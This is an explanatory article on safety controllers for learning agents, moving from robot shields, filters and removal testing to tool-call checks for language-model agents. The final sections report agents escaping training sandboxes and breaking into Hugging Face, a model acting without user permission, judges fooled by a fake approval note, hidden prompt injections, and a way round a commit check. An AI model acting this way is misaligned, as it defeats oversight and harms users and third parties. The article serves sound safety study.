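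The theorem doesn't explain all of these results. The half-cheetah's planning controller used a threshold of 0.2, and one version of the driving controller used 0.08. At a discount of 0.99, the middle term of the formula is then 20 or 8, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. The evidence that those policies are safe without the controller comes from the experiments, which used eight or ten training runs per method.

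### Emergency stops

The crudest way to end a run is to cut the motors, and the fallback then only has to leave the machine somewhere harmless. Wagener and colleagues extend their theorem to fallbacks that can do things the agent can't, including an external kill switch. The agent must still have an acceptable action wherever the switch could trigger. A rule that cuts power when a fast robot is 2 metres from a wall fails this condition if the robot needs 3 metres to stop, because by then the agent can't avoid the switch. The rule must trigger at the last action that could still have prevented the crash.

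Stopping early can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot loses one point per second, a delivery earns 20, and the trip takes another 60 seconds. Finishing scores −40, so the robot does better by triggering the stop, which scores 0. Hamilton and colleagues had the same problem with the pendulum, where a fall ends the run. They added 5 to the reward at every step so that most rewards were positive and the agent gained by staying upright. A penalty for stopping would also work if it were larger than any loss the agent could avoid by stopping. SAILR avoids the problem by assuming that rewards are never negative.

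Frequent stops also leave the agent with little practice in the later parts of its task. If an untrained policy has a 1% chance of triggering the switch at each step, fewer than one run in a hundred reaches step 500. If the chance is 0.1%, about 61% of runs reach it. Engineers can start some runs partway through the task if they can put the machine there safely. On real hardware, someone may also have to reset the machine after every stop, but a fallback that hands control back lets practice continue.

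### A filter and a safety reward together

If interventions are frequent, stopping the run at each one wastes most of the training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) lets the run continue, using a filter that corrects unsafe actions as little as possible and a reward term that scores every action the agent proposes. The method is meant for training in simulation, where the filter can use exact positions. The finished robot runs without the filter, which would need computing time and accurate position estimates that a walking robot often lacks.

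Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from an obstacle and proposes driving straight at it at 0.5 metres per second. With the filter's α set to 1 per second, it may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so the filter reduces the command to that. The safety reward is

min(allowed speed − proposed speed, 0) + exp(−correction²/σ²) − 1,

where σ is now a scale for the size of corrections. With σ at 0.5, the first part is −0.2 and the rest about −0.15, for a total of −0.35. If the robot had proposed 0.4 metres per second, the total would be −0.14, so the reward shows the policy which way to improve. The exponential part can never fall below −1, which keeps one wild proposal from dominating it, while the first part continues to grow with the excess speed.

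In the paper's navigation task, the safety reward has a weight of 100, so the proposal to drive at 0.5 receives a penalty of 35 points, while a step towards the goal at full speed receives a reward of only 20. In the docking experiments, by contrast, the penalty for an intervention was tiny compared with the reward for success.

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the navigation policy and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. Reaching the goal counted as success, and hitting an obstacle or wall as failure.

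| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter is better evidence of harmful dependence than the docking agents are. Without the filter, it navigated worse than the policy trained with no protection.

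Most of the improvement without a filter came from the reward. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward beat the reward-only policy by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be chance in 1,000 tests. The gap was larger when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training, at 91.7% against 87.6%. Random variation in the test layouts probably doesn't explain that gap, though another training run might give a different one. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and made learning faster.

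Even after the combined training, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. A policy can lose most of its dependence on the filter and still be far less safe without it.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and transferred them to the robot without further training. Without a filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It climbed 14-centimetre wooden steps and several outdoor staircases without any sensor that could see them. On 30-centimetre indoor steps, a policy trained without the filter and safety reward caught its feet and stumbled, while the policy trained with both went up and down. These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware. They are weaker evidence about how often the robot fails, because the paper gives no success rates for them. The comparison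 on the indoor steps also can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the safety reward, because the policy that stumbled lacked both.

### Fading the controller out

Engineers can also let the agent experience some consequences of its actions while most of the protection remains. Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agents trained behind a shield for 1,000 attempts, and then the researchers either removed the shield at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

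The table counts violations over 5,000 training attempts and again after training, averaged across the six worlds.

| Shield | Violations in training | Violations after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

A shield that fades slowly blocks mistakes for longer, which explains part of the difference in violations during training. The counts after training are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by a factor of 100. Even agents whose shield was removed suddenly had about half as many violations as agents that never had one.

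The route example shows how fading changes the agent's incentives. If the controller works with probability q, the fast route is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [9q − 100(1 − q)] = 21.8q − 12.

This falls below the slow route's 8 once q drops below about 92%, so even a small loss of protection makes the slow route the better choice. But the robot can learn this only through collisions. If q falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 trips and the robot takes 150 trips to change its route, it will have hit about two people by then. Fading therefore belongs in a simulator or on a course with padded dummies.

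Early training behind the shield helps the agent learn the task as well as keeping it safe. In one of the grid worlds, the agent had to reach the opposite corner while avoiding patrolling robots. Agents without a shield learned to stay in their own corner, where no patrol could reach them, and scored about −100, against a best possible score of 991. A shield prevents the collisions that teach this excessive caution, so the agent gets more chances to reach the goal. When Carr and colleagues later withdrew the shield, the agents had already learned that reaching the goal was rewarded.

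Fading is a very simple curriculum, which is a planned sequence of training conditions. Wagener and colleagues describe curriculum induction, a 2020 method by Turchetta and colleagues that also protects the agent with interventions and trains it to avoid them. According to Wagener and colleagues, this method relies on a more complicated kind of constrained optimisation, doesn't specify how to construct the interventions, and doesn't guarantee performance. SAILR achieves its intended properties with ordinary reinforcement learning.

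### Choosing a method

If every crash happens in a simulator, the agent may not need a controller during training. Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues consistently found that agents trained with no controller and a penalty for violations were among the best performers. Yang and colleagues' policy trained with only the reward performed nearly as well without a filter as the one trained with both the reward and the filter. A controller is useful in simulation when unprotected agents crash too early to discover the goal, as in the grid worlds, or when it makes training much faster. In that case engineers can fade it out, since the remaining collisions do no damage.

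On a real machine, the choice depends largely on what happens after an intervention. Ending the run suits a task with short attempts and an easy reset, such as a robot arm that returns to its starting position. It also has the strongest theoretical support, provided that the fallback is reliable from the start and the rule always leaves the policy at least one allowed action. A robot in a crowded room would rarely finish a run if every intervention ended it, so a filter with a graded safety reward makes better use of its time. Engineers then need to measure how unsafe each proposed action was, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than only record that the filter acted.

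None of this helps much when the controller has information that the policy lacks. At the blind doorway, a safety reward based on ceiling cameras would penalize the robot for failing to brake for somebody it couldn't see. To make the robot avoid the doorway, engineers have to make the penalty nearly as large as the one for a collision, or train the robot in a simulator where it hits the people it fails to notice.

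## Testing whether the controller can be removed

A network trained to work without its safety controller may still be unsafe alone. The best navigation policy in the CBF-RL experiments still failed on 7.3% of attempts without its filter. Engineers therefore have to test the network they intend to deploy, starting with the tests that put nobody at risk. They can first count how often the controller intervenes, then switch it off in simulation and search for the worst cases. If the results are good enough, they can let the real machine run while the controller only records what it would have done, and then remove the controller in stages.

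### Counting interventions with the controller on

Suppose the corridor robot makes 10,000 trips with its controller on. Now imagine each trip again with the controller off, but with the same people in the corridor and the same random numbers in the robot's software. The two versions are identical until the first intervention. If a trip has no intervention, the unprotected version goes the same way to the end, and fails only if the protected one failed too. Therefore

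chance of failure without the controller ≤ chance of an intervention + chance of a failure with no intervention before it.

The last term covers failures that the monitor missed. Engineers can measure both terms with the controller on, so they never have to run an unsafe test.

Suppose 12 of the 10,000 trips contain an intervention and the monitor misses no failures. The observed rate is 0.12%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer such trips would occur only 5% of the time, which is about 0.19% here. If no trips contain an intervention, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trips, or about 0.01% for 30,000 trips.

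The table shows how many trips engineers need to reach a given limit. A trip counts if it contains an intervention, a missed failure or both.

| Trips that count | Total trips for a limit of 0.1% | Total trips for a limit of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 12 | 19,400 | 194,000 |

Engineers should choose the number of trips in advance. If they keep adding trips until the result looks good enough, the true rate will exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

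A policy that takes the fast route past the blind doorway would fail this test quickly, with about 20 interventions in its first 100 trips. As calculated earlier, removing the controller reduces the score by less than 0.1 points per trip only if the policy needs a rescue on fewer than one trip in 1,100. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, we need about 3,300 trips without an intervention.

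The bound counts every intervention as a prevented failure, so it can be far too pessimistic. It works best with a controller that intervenes only at the last moment. A smallest-correction filter may adjust harmless actions on almost every run, as it did in the spacecraft docking experiments, and the bound is then close to 100% even if the policy is safe by itself. The SAILR theorem relies on the same comparison of runs with and without the controller, but the intervention count is measured on one finished network and doesn't depend on how well training went.

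### What breaks the bound

The limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose the robot practises at night, and its policy never brakes for people who step out of the doorway. If somebody steps out on one trip in 1,000, the controller intervenes about that often. In the daytime, when somebody steps out on one trip in five, the policy needs a rescue each time. Removing the controller can also change the conditions. Staff who have learned that the robot always stops may walk closer to it than they otherwise would.

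The two versions of a trip are also identical only if the policy can't observe the controller. A signal that reports each intervention is harmless because it stays at zero until the first intervention, whether the controller is on or off. But if the policy receives the monitor's reading of the safety margin, removing the monitor removes that input, and the policy may behave differently from the first step. Removing the controller can also change the trip if its computing time delays every command by a few hundredths of a second. Engineers should disconnect such signals and match the delays before they start counting, while leaving the controller able to act.

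Test trips may also be shorter than real use. If a test trip lasts ten minutes, an eight-hour shift contains 48 such periods, so a limit of 0.01% per trip becomes about 0.5% per shift. That holds only if each period starts in conditions like those at the start of a test trip. A ten-minute test can't reveal a fault that appears only when the battery is low or a sensor has drifted for several hours.

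### Switching it off in simulation

Engineers can use a simulator to find out how many of the 12 interventions prevented a failure. They restart it from the state recorded just before each intervention, with the controller off, and let the policy continue. If 3 of the 12 runs end in a collision and the other 9 do not, the upper limit falls from 0.19% to about 0.08%. This figure is less reliable than the original because it depends on how the simulated robot and people behave after each restart.

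The intervention count is also a check on the simulator. If the controller intervenes on 0.12% of real trips but only 0.02% of simulated ones, the simulator is missing most of the situations that trigger interventions, and a clean record in simulation is weak evidence that the controller can be removed.

Engineers should compare the number of failures with the controller on and off, because average return can hide the agent's dependence on the controller. Suppose the controller raises a false alarm on 5% of trips, with a 1-point penalty each time, and prevents a collision on one trip in 5,000. Removing it eliminates the false alarms, which adds 0.05 points per trip. The collisions it no longer prevents carry a penalty of 109 points each, which subtracts about 0.02 points per trip. The average return therefore rises, although the robot now hits somebody on one trip in 5,000.

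A small number of tests can also fail to show that a policy depends on the controller. With 100 tests of each policy, Hamilton and colleagues could detect a drop in the docking rate from 92% to 34%. But if a policy has no failures in 100 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3%.

The tests must use the network that engineers will deploy, because training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce policies of very different quality. If a method produces ten networks, nine of which never fail and one of which fails on 10% of trips, its average failure rate is 1%, which is wrong for every one of them. Published results are an even worse guide to a particular network. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate comparisons of safe training methods from the original code, they found inconsistencies that favoured the safe methods, such as an easier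 range of starting conditions in some studies. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they accounted for these inconsistencies.

Choosing the best of many candidates creates a similar problem. A network with a true intervention rate of 0.01% has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without an intervention. If engineers test 20 such networks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so by luck. They should test the network they choose again on new trips, and repeat the whole test whenever they retrain it.

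### Searching for the worst case

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its time on uneventful trips. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly, and in particular for the most likely ones. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The system under test reacts as it normally would. The search program uses reinforcement learning to maximise

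failure bonus − miss distance + Σ log(probability of each disturbance).

The reward includes the bonus only if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it includes a penalty proportional to how far the system was from failing, which guides the search towards near misses and then towards failures. The last term favours likely events. Without it, the search could return a collision that nobody could have prevented, such as one with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment.

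For example, the corridor robot might collide with somebody who hesitates and then turns back. Each of those actions has a probability of 10%, and the logarithms of the two probabilities add up to −4.6. The robot might also collide with somebody who leaps sideways, an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the logarithm of which is −6.9. The first collision scores higher, so engineers learn about it first.

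Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 search iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. They had chosen starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so this isn't a failure rate. Many of the near collisions required improbable flying, such as a sudden steep climb towards another aircraft. But in some encounters between three aircraft, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

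A second version of the method, particularly well suited to testing removal, runs two simulators side by side with the same random seeds and rewards the search for finding cases where the first fails and the second does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, the search returned 27,000 flight paths, including 28 in which only ACAS X allowed a near collision. When the search was reversed to look for failures of only the older system, it found 39. To test a removal, engineers can run the policy without its controller in the first simulator and with it in the second. The search then looks for the most likely situations in which the policy still needs the controller.

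Finding no failures is stronger evidence of safety when the search algorithm is better at finding them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used, and found them more efficiently. But no search of this kind can prove that a policy is safe. Lee and colleagues point out that when the search returns a path without a failure, either no failure was possible from that starting point or the search missed it.

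### Proving properties of the network

Formal verification can rule out failures, but only for a precisely stated property. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

As a tiny example, suppose a network computes a speed command from one sensor reading x between 0 and 1, using the formula

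command = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5),

and engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 0.6. The first part is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so a crude estimate allows commands up to 1 and proves nothing. The verifier then splits the inputs at 0.5. Below 0.5, the second part is zero and the command equals x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the command is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. The property holds on both halves, so it holds everywhere. Real verifiers repeat this kind of estimate and split across thousands of units, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

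*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verification tools in an annual competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 138 million, but the problems for the largest network, an image classifier, were very narrow. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one picture could alter the classifier's answer. A proof therefore covers only that picture and very similar ones, not every picture with a person in it.

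The problems closest to removing a safety controller involved much smaller networks. One set covered nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and combined the policy, the machine's dynamics and a safety certificate. The verifier had to show that, throughout a bounded region of states, the certificate respects the safety limits and the machine never leaves the certified states. Another set concerned the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. The network had 275 parameters, and a small neural network stood in for the drone's true dynamics.

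The most useful proof for removal would show that the policy never outputs an action that the intervention rule would reject, in any state the machine can reach. The controller would then never act, and removing it would change nothing as long as the model of the machine is accurate. Such a proof might be feasible for a small policy whose only inputs are a distance and a speed, but not for one that takes camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person.

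Verifiers can also be wrong. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the required condition by up to a millionth, they recorded incorrect results from five of the seven tools, though none from α,β-CROWN. Most of the incorrect results came from a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to give proofs. The tolerance was necessary because rounding made the same network give slightly different outputs for the same input on different hardware. Engineers should therefore prove properties with some margin, and run their other tests on the computer that will go into the machine.

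### Recording without acting

The next step is to run the real machine while the monitor still checks every action but no longer changes any. This leaves the policy unprotected, so engineers should first work out how many failures the test could cause. At a failure-rate limit of 0.19% per trip, 1,000 trips could produce about two failures. At 0.01%, they would produce 0.1 on average.

Engineers can reduce the danger of testing by keeping a last-resort rule active. They could record every time the corridor robot has less than half a metre of clearance beyond its stopping distance, but let the brakes take over only when that extra clearance reaches zero. They can then see whether the robot recovers on its own, and the last-resort brake can usually still prevent a collision.

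The recordings separate four cases that the earlier count mixed together. If the monitor would have intervened and the trip ended well, the intervention would probably have been unnecessary. If it would have intervened and the robot hit something, the policy still needs the controller. If the robot hit something and the monitor recorded no alarm, the monitor missed a hazard. A trip with neither an alarm nor a collision is the desired outcome. The share of unnecessary interventions also shows how much time the controller wastes, which engineers need to know before they decide whether to remove it.

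### Removing it in stages

The first trips without the controller should be where a failure would do little harm, for example with one slow robot, at night, in a corridor closed to patients. Engineers can then add robots, raise the speed and open busier corridors. They should change one condition at a time so they can tell which change caused a problem.

Before each stage begins, engineers should write down the condition for going back. Suppose the earlier tests gave a limit of 0.01% per trip and the monitor is still recording. In the next 1,000 trips, it should record about 0.1 alarms on average. If the limit is right, the chance of two or more trips with an alarm is less than 0.5%, so a second trip with an alarm is good evidence that conditions have changed. The engineers should then switch the controller back on for every robot and investigate, because waiting for a collision would give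 a much later warning.

Engineers can go back to the controller only if it still works. They should keep its sensors and software on the machine through every stage and test the brakes regularly, since a fallback that nobody has used for a year may have failed unnoticed. The policy may also have changed in that time, so the controller may no longer suit it.

### What standards ask of a controller that stays

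If the tests don't justify removing the controller, it becomes a permanent safety component and has to meet the standards for one. In aviation, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out how to supervise software that engineers can't certify in the usual way, including neural networks. The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft but allows for other uses.

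Designers have to work out where the controller provides protection:

coverage = (states where some monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (states where some fallback can keep the aircraft safe),

where ∩ means that both conditions must hold. The standard forbids use of the system outside this region. If the corridor robot's monitor can't detect glass doors and its brakes are unreliable on ramps, the robot would have to stay away from both. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by people who worked on the standard, explain that designers can fill such gaps with additional monitors or fallbacks.

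Designers must also measure every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and ensure that the system detects and handles controller failures. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth. It also advises against using a controller to make up for a badly designed system.

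According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance that the function they supervise would otherwise need. If a network does a job where failure could be catastrophic, the controller has to meet the strictest level and the network doesn't. If the controller is removed, the network has to meet that level itself, and a network is usually much harder to certify than a braking rule. ASTM lists another advantage of keeping the controller, that engineers can update the network after certification with few other changes. Without the controller, each new version of the network needs the full series of tests.

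Road vehicles come under different standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262 also lets engineers assign the strictest safety level to a simple monitor and a lower level to the complex part it supervises, provided the two are sufficiently independent.

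### Deciding from the costs

Let K be the cost of keeping the controller for one trip, including false alarms, maintenance and sensors. Let L be the cost of one failure and u the upper limit on the chance of failure without the controller. Removal makes sense only if

u × L < K.

If the robot completes n trips without an intervention, u is about 3/n, so the controller can be removed only once n exceeds 3L/K.

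Suppose the controller costs 5 cents a trip and the worst possible accident is a dented trolley, which costs $200. The robot needs to make 12,000 trips without an intervention before the controller can be removed. If it makes 10,000 trips and the controller intervenes on 12 of them, u is 0.19% and the possible damage is 39 cents a trip, so the controller should stay. Even if replaying the interventions showed that all 12 were unnecessary, u would still be 0.03% and the possible damage 6 cents a trip, which is more than the controller costs. The cost of retesting each new version of the policy also counts against removal. Engineers can divide that cost by the number of trips the version will make and subtract the result from K.

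If the robot could instead injure somebody, at a cost of $1 million, it would need 60 million trips without an intervention. A fleet of 500 robots, each making 40 trips a day, would take more than eight years to complete them, and the engineers would have to leave the policy unchanged throughout. They would do better to keep a simple braking rule and work on reducing its false alarms.

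## Safety checks and step limits for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a neural network that generates text and is connected to tools such as a file system, an e-mail account or a payment service. At each step, the model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. Every call passes through that program, so engineers can put a safety controller there without changing the model.

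### Monitors and fallbacks for tool calls

A language-model agent might pay a supplier's invoice by reading it, looking up the account, sending the money and e-mailing a receipt. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists safeguards for such agents, including permission gates, spending and time budgets, channels for human approval, and ways to undo an action. The main safeguards correspond to the parts of a robot's safety controller.

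| Safeguard | Monitor | Intervention rule | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action check | Examines each proposed call | The call breaks a rule, or a second model scores it as too risky | Refuse the call and give the reason |
| Permissions | Compares the call with a list of allowed tools, files and accounts | The call is not on the list | Refuse the call |
| Approval | Recognises calls that nobody can undo | The call is one of these | Hold the call and ask a person |
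| Step limit | Counts calls, repeated errors or money spent | The count reaches the limit | End the run and report what is unfinished |

Permissions, like masking, limit which actions an agent can take. For example, engineers can leave the payment tool out of an assistant that only files invoices. Human approval works only while few agents need an answer at once, which was also the problem for Waymo's cars during the power cut. Engineers therefore usually save it for steps like sending money or deleting the only copy of a file.

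### Ending a stalled run

An agent stalls when it keeps rerunning a failing test or searching for a file that doesn't exist. The simplest remedy is to retry a few times and then stop. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, a report on robots run by language models, work out what retries achieve. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and α the chance that the agent judges the result correctly. The chance of a true success within k attempts is

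pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

is the chance that the agent tries again. With p at 50% and α at 90%, three attempts give 79%, five give 87%, and no number gives more than 90%. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent. An agent that repeats the same wrong command gains nothing from a retry, so a limit on identical failures can be much lower than the limit on total steps.

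Retries are also dangerous when the action is irreversible. In this example, 5% of first attempts succeed but look like failures. If the action is a payment, the assistant pays twice when it retries after one of these, so it should check the account before trying again.

A step limit can interrupt useful work too. If the agent has deleted an old file but not yet written the new one, ending the run leaves the user with neither. Engineers can reserve the last few steps for tidying up, or save a copy of the files at the start and restore it if the run is cut off. Like the corridor robot's stall timer, the limit also has to allow for waiting, such as while a long calculation finishes.

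### Where the match with robots fails

A braking rule can predict where a car will be in 0.1 seconds, but no comparable formula predicts what a stranger will do with an e-mail. Software does have some advantages. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can read the exact contents of its files and that most commands report whether they failed. Engineers can also test a script on a disposable copy of the files first, although this doesn't help with consequences outside the computer.

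A check on an agent's tool calls can miss actions the agent takes through a script. If the agent writes a script that publishes code and runs it later, the check covers only the request to run the script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the core of the operating system, which also handles the script's actions. Under one of its rules, the system blocks any attempt to commit code (record it in the project's history) unless the tests have passed, and gives the agent the reason. An agent could still get past a rule that looks for the usual commit program's name by writing its own version of the program.

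Someone also has to define "unsafe". Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give their agents. Of the rules that a computer could check, 74% depended on the project or the current task. For example, enforcing "Run the full test suite" requires knowing which command runs it. *ActPlane* lets the agent fill in such details but doesn't let it weaken rules that were in place before it started.

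Conversation is even harder to check for safety. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) apply shielding from robotics to systems used in small talk, autism therapy and schools. A second model monitors the conversation and can reject a reply, request another or redirect the exchange. They don't claim formal guarantees, because the system can't determine a person's state with certainty, and social norms are hard to turn into tests. Harm can also build up over many replies that are each acceptable on their own.

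Refusal is a better fallback than braking in one respect, because a refused transfer leaves the money where it was, while a car needs 10 metres to stop. But refusing a transfer for rent that is due today makes the rent late. Ramnauth and colleagues also warn that a reply that misses the urgency of someone's distress can make the distress worse, and a stock refusal could easily miss that urgency.

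### Which rules a check can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a check can enforce perfectly if it has to decide before each action and can't take the action back. "Perfectly" means that no violation gets through and that the check never alters a run that obeys the rule. The main theorem is that this is possible exactly when two conditions hold:

- the rule is a safety property, so every violation happens at an identifiable moment
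- the check can work out, from the actions so far and the information it receives, whether the next action would break the rule.

If both conditions hold, the check blocks exactly the actions that would break the rule. The first condition is necessary because without it, some violations never become definite. At every step of such a violation, the run could still satisfy the rule, so the check has to allow each step and therefore the whole violation.

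Ray's example is an assistant that handles e-mail and payments under three rules. It must not send personal information to anyone off an approved list, it must not pay any recipient more than a set amount per day, and it must send nothing after the user withdraws access. The payment cap needs a running daily total for each recipient. If the cap is $500 and a recipient has already received $420 that day, the check allows a payment of $80 but refuses one of $100. The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the agent could reset the total by giving the next day's date. The withdrawal rule needs only a yes-or-no record of whether the user has withdrawn access.

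The rule about personal information is different because applying it requires judging whether a message contains any. The theorem covers this rule only if that judgement is always right.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. After a payment, the confirmation could always still come, and refusing the payment would block runs in which it would have come. A check can enforce the stricter rule that the assistant must confirm a payment before doing anything else, but the assistant may still stop without confirming it.

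The theorem treats a refusal as having no effect on the outside world. It therefore counts the late rent as safe.

### What the checks miss and what they block

When a fallible model judges an agent's actions, catching more violations usually means blocking more harmless actions. Its errors also add up over a run. Ray's simplest guarantee keeps the chance of a violation below 5% over 50 steps only if the judge misses no more than 0.1% of violations.

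Current judges can block many ordinary requests when their thresholds are set to guarantee a low miss rate. Ray had 23 language models score 132 short instructions, made up of 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals. With the threshold set to guarantee at most 10% misses, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With a 5% target, every judge had to block everything, because each calibration used only 17 or 18 attacks, too few to guarantee that miss rate even if a judge caught them all. Attackers can also mislead a judge. Adding a short note that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

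Ray then tested two judges separately in front of a working agent, running the agent 949 times with each judge and 949 times with neither. Some of the material the agent read contained hidden instructions from an attacker.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient judge | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict judge | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

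The strict judge stopped about nine in ten of the successful attacks, but the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. The lenient judge reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance. The agent was weak to begin with, so the reduction in completed tasks might be quite different for a more capable one.

On 361 personal-assistant tasks, *ActPlane* prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and the agents' work took 1.9% longer. Another model had written the rules, which were in place before each task began, so the remaining unsafe behaviour may include dangers that no rule mentioned as well as cases where a rule failed.

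Neither result would justify letting an agent make large payments without a person's approval. A spending cap is more dependable because enforcing it takes only arithmetic.

### Isolation in training, monitoring afterwards

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since rebuilt the environments in which it trains its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls that cut the cluster off from the internet. The models use a stored copy of the web during training instead. The cutoff will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model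 training*. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report.

These barriers are controllers used only during training. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, on system-level controls and on monitoring, which is permanent.

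On 20 September a model in training got past its isolation by using a network configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also had teams of its own agents attack the barriers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found ways out of the virtual machines but no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing.

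Those monitors are slow by the standards of robotics. OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay of a known attack is an easy test, so the September escape is better evidence. The system flagged that escape within 15 minutes, while it was happening, and a person began to review it three minutes later. An agent that makes a call every five seconds would make more than 200 calls in 18 minutes. Such monitoring can cut short a long break-in, but stopping a single bad payment requires a check before the payment is made.

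Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI says it can't yet make one as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover only this stage of training, so a model that satisfies them still needs separate evidence before it leaves the sandbox.

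OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

### Avoidance or reliance

If a check silently refuses forbidden calls during training without penalizing the model, the model has no reason to stop proposing them, just as the corridor robot had no reason to avoid the doorway. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers adjust the programs that score a model's work so that attempts to hack the test environment lose marks. A large enough penalty should teach the model to avoid such attempts, but the guidelines are a recommendation, not an experimental result.

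Ray's experiments don't settle the question either. In a further set of 389 paired runs, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the judge in place. Ray concludes that a refusal changes what the agent tries next, though a few such cases could come from variation between runs. The agent's network stayed the same throughout, so these runs show how an agent reacts to a refusal but not what it would learn from thousands of them.

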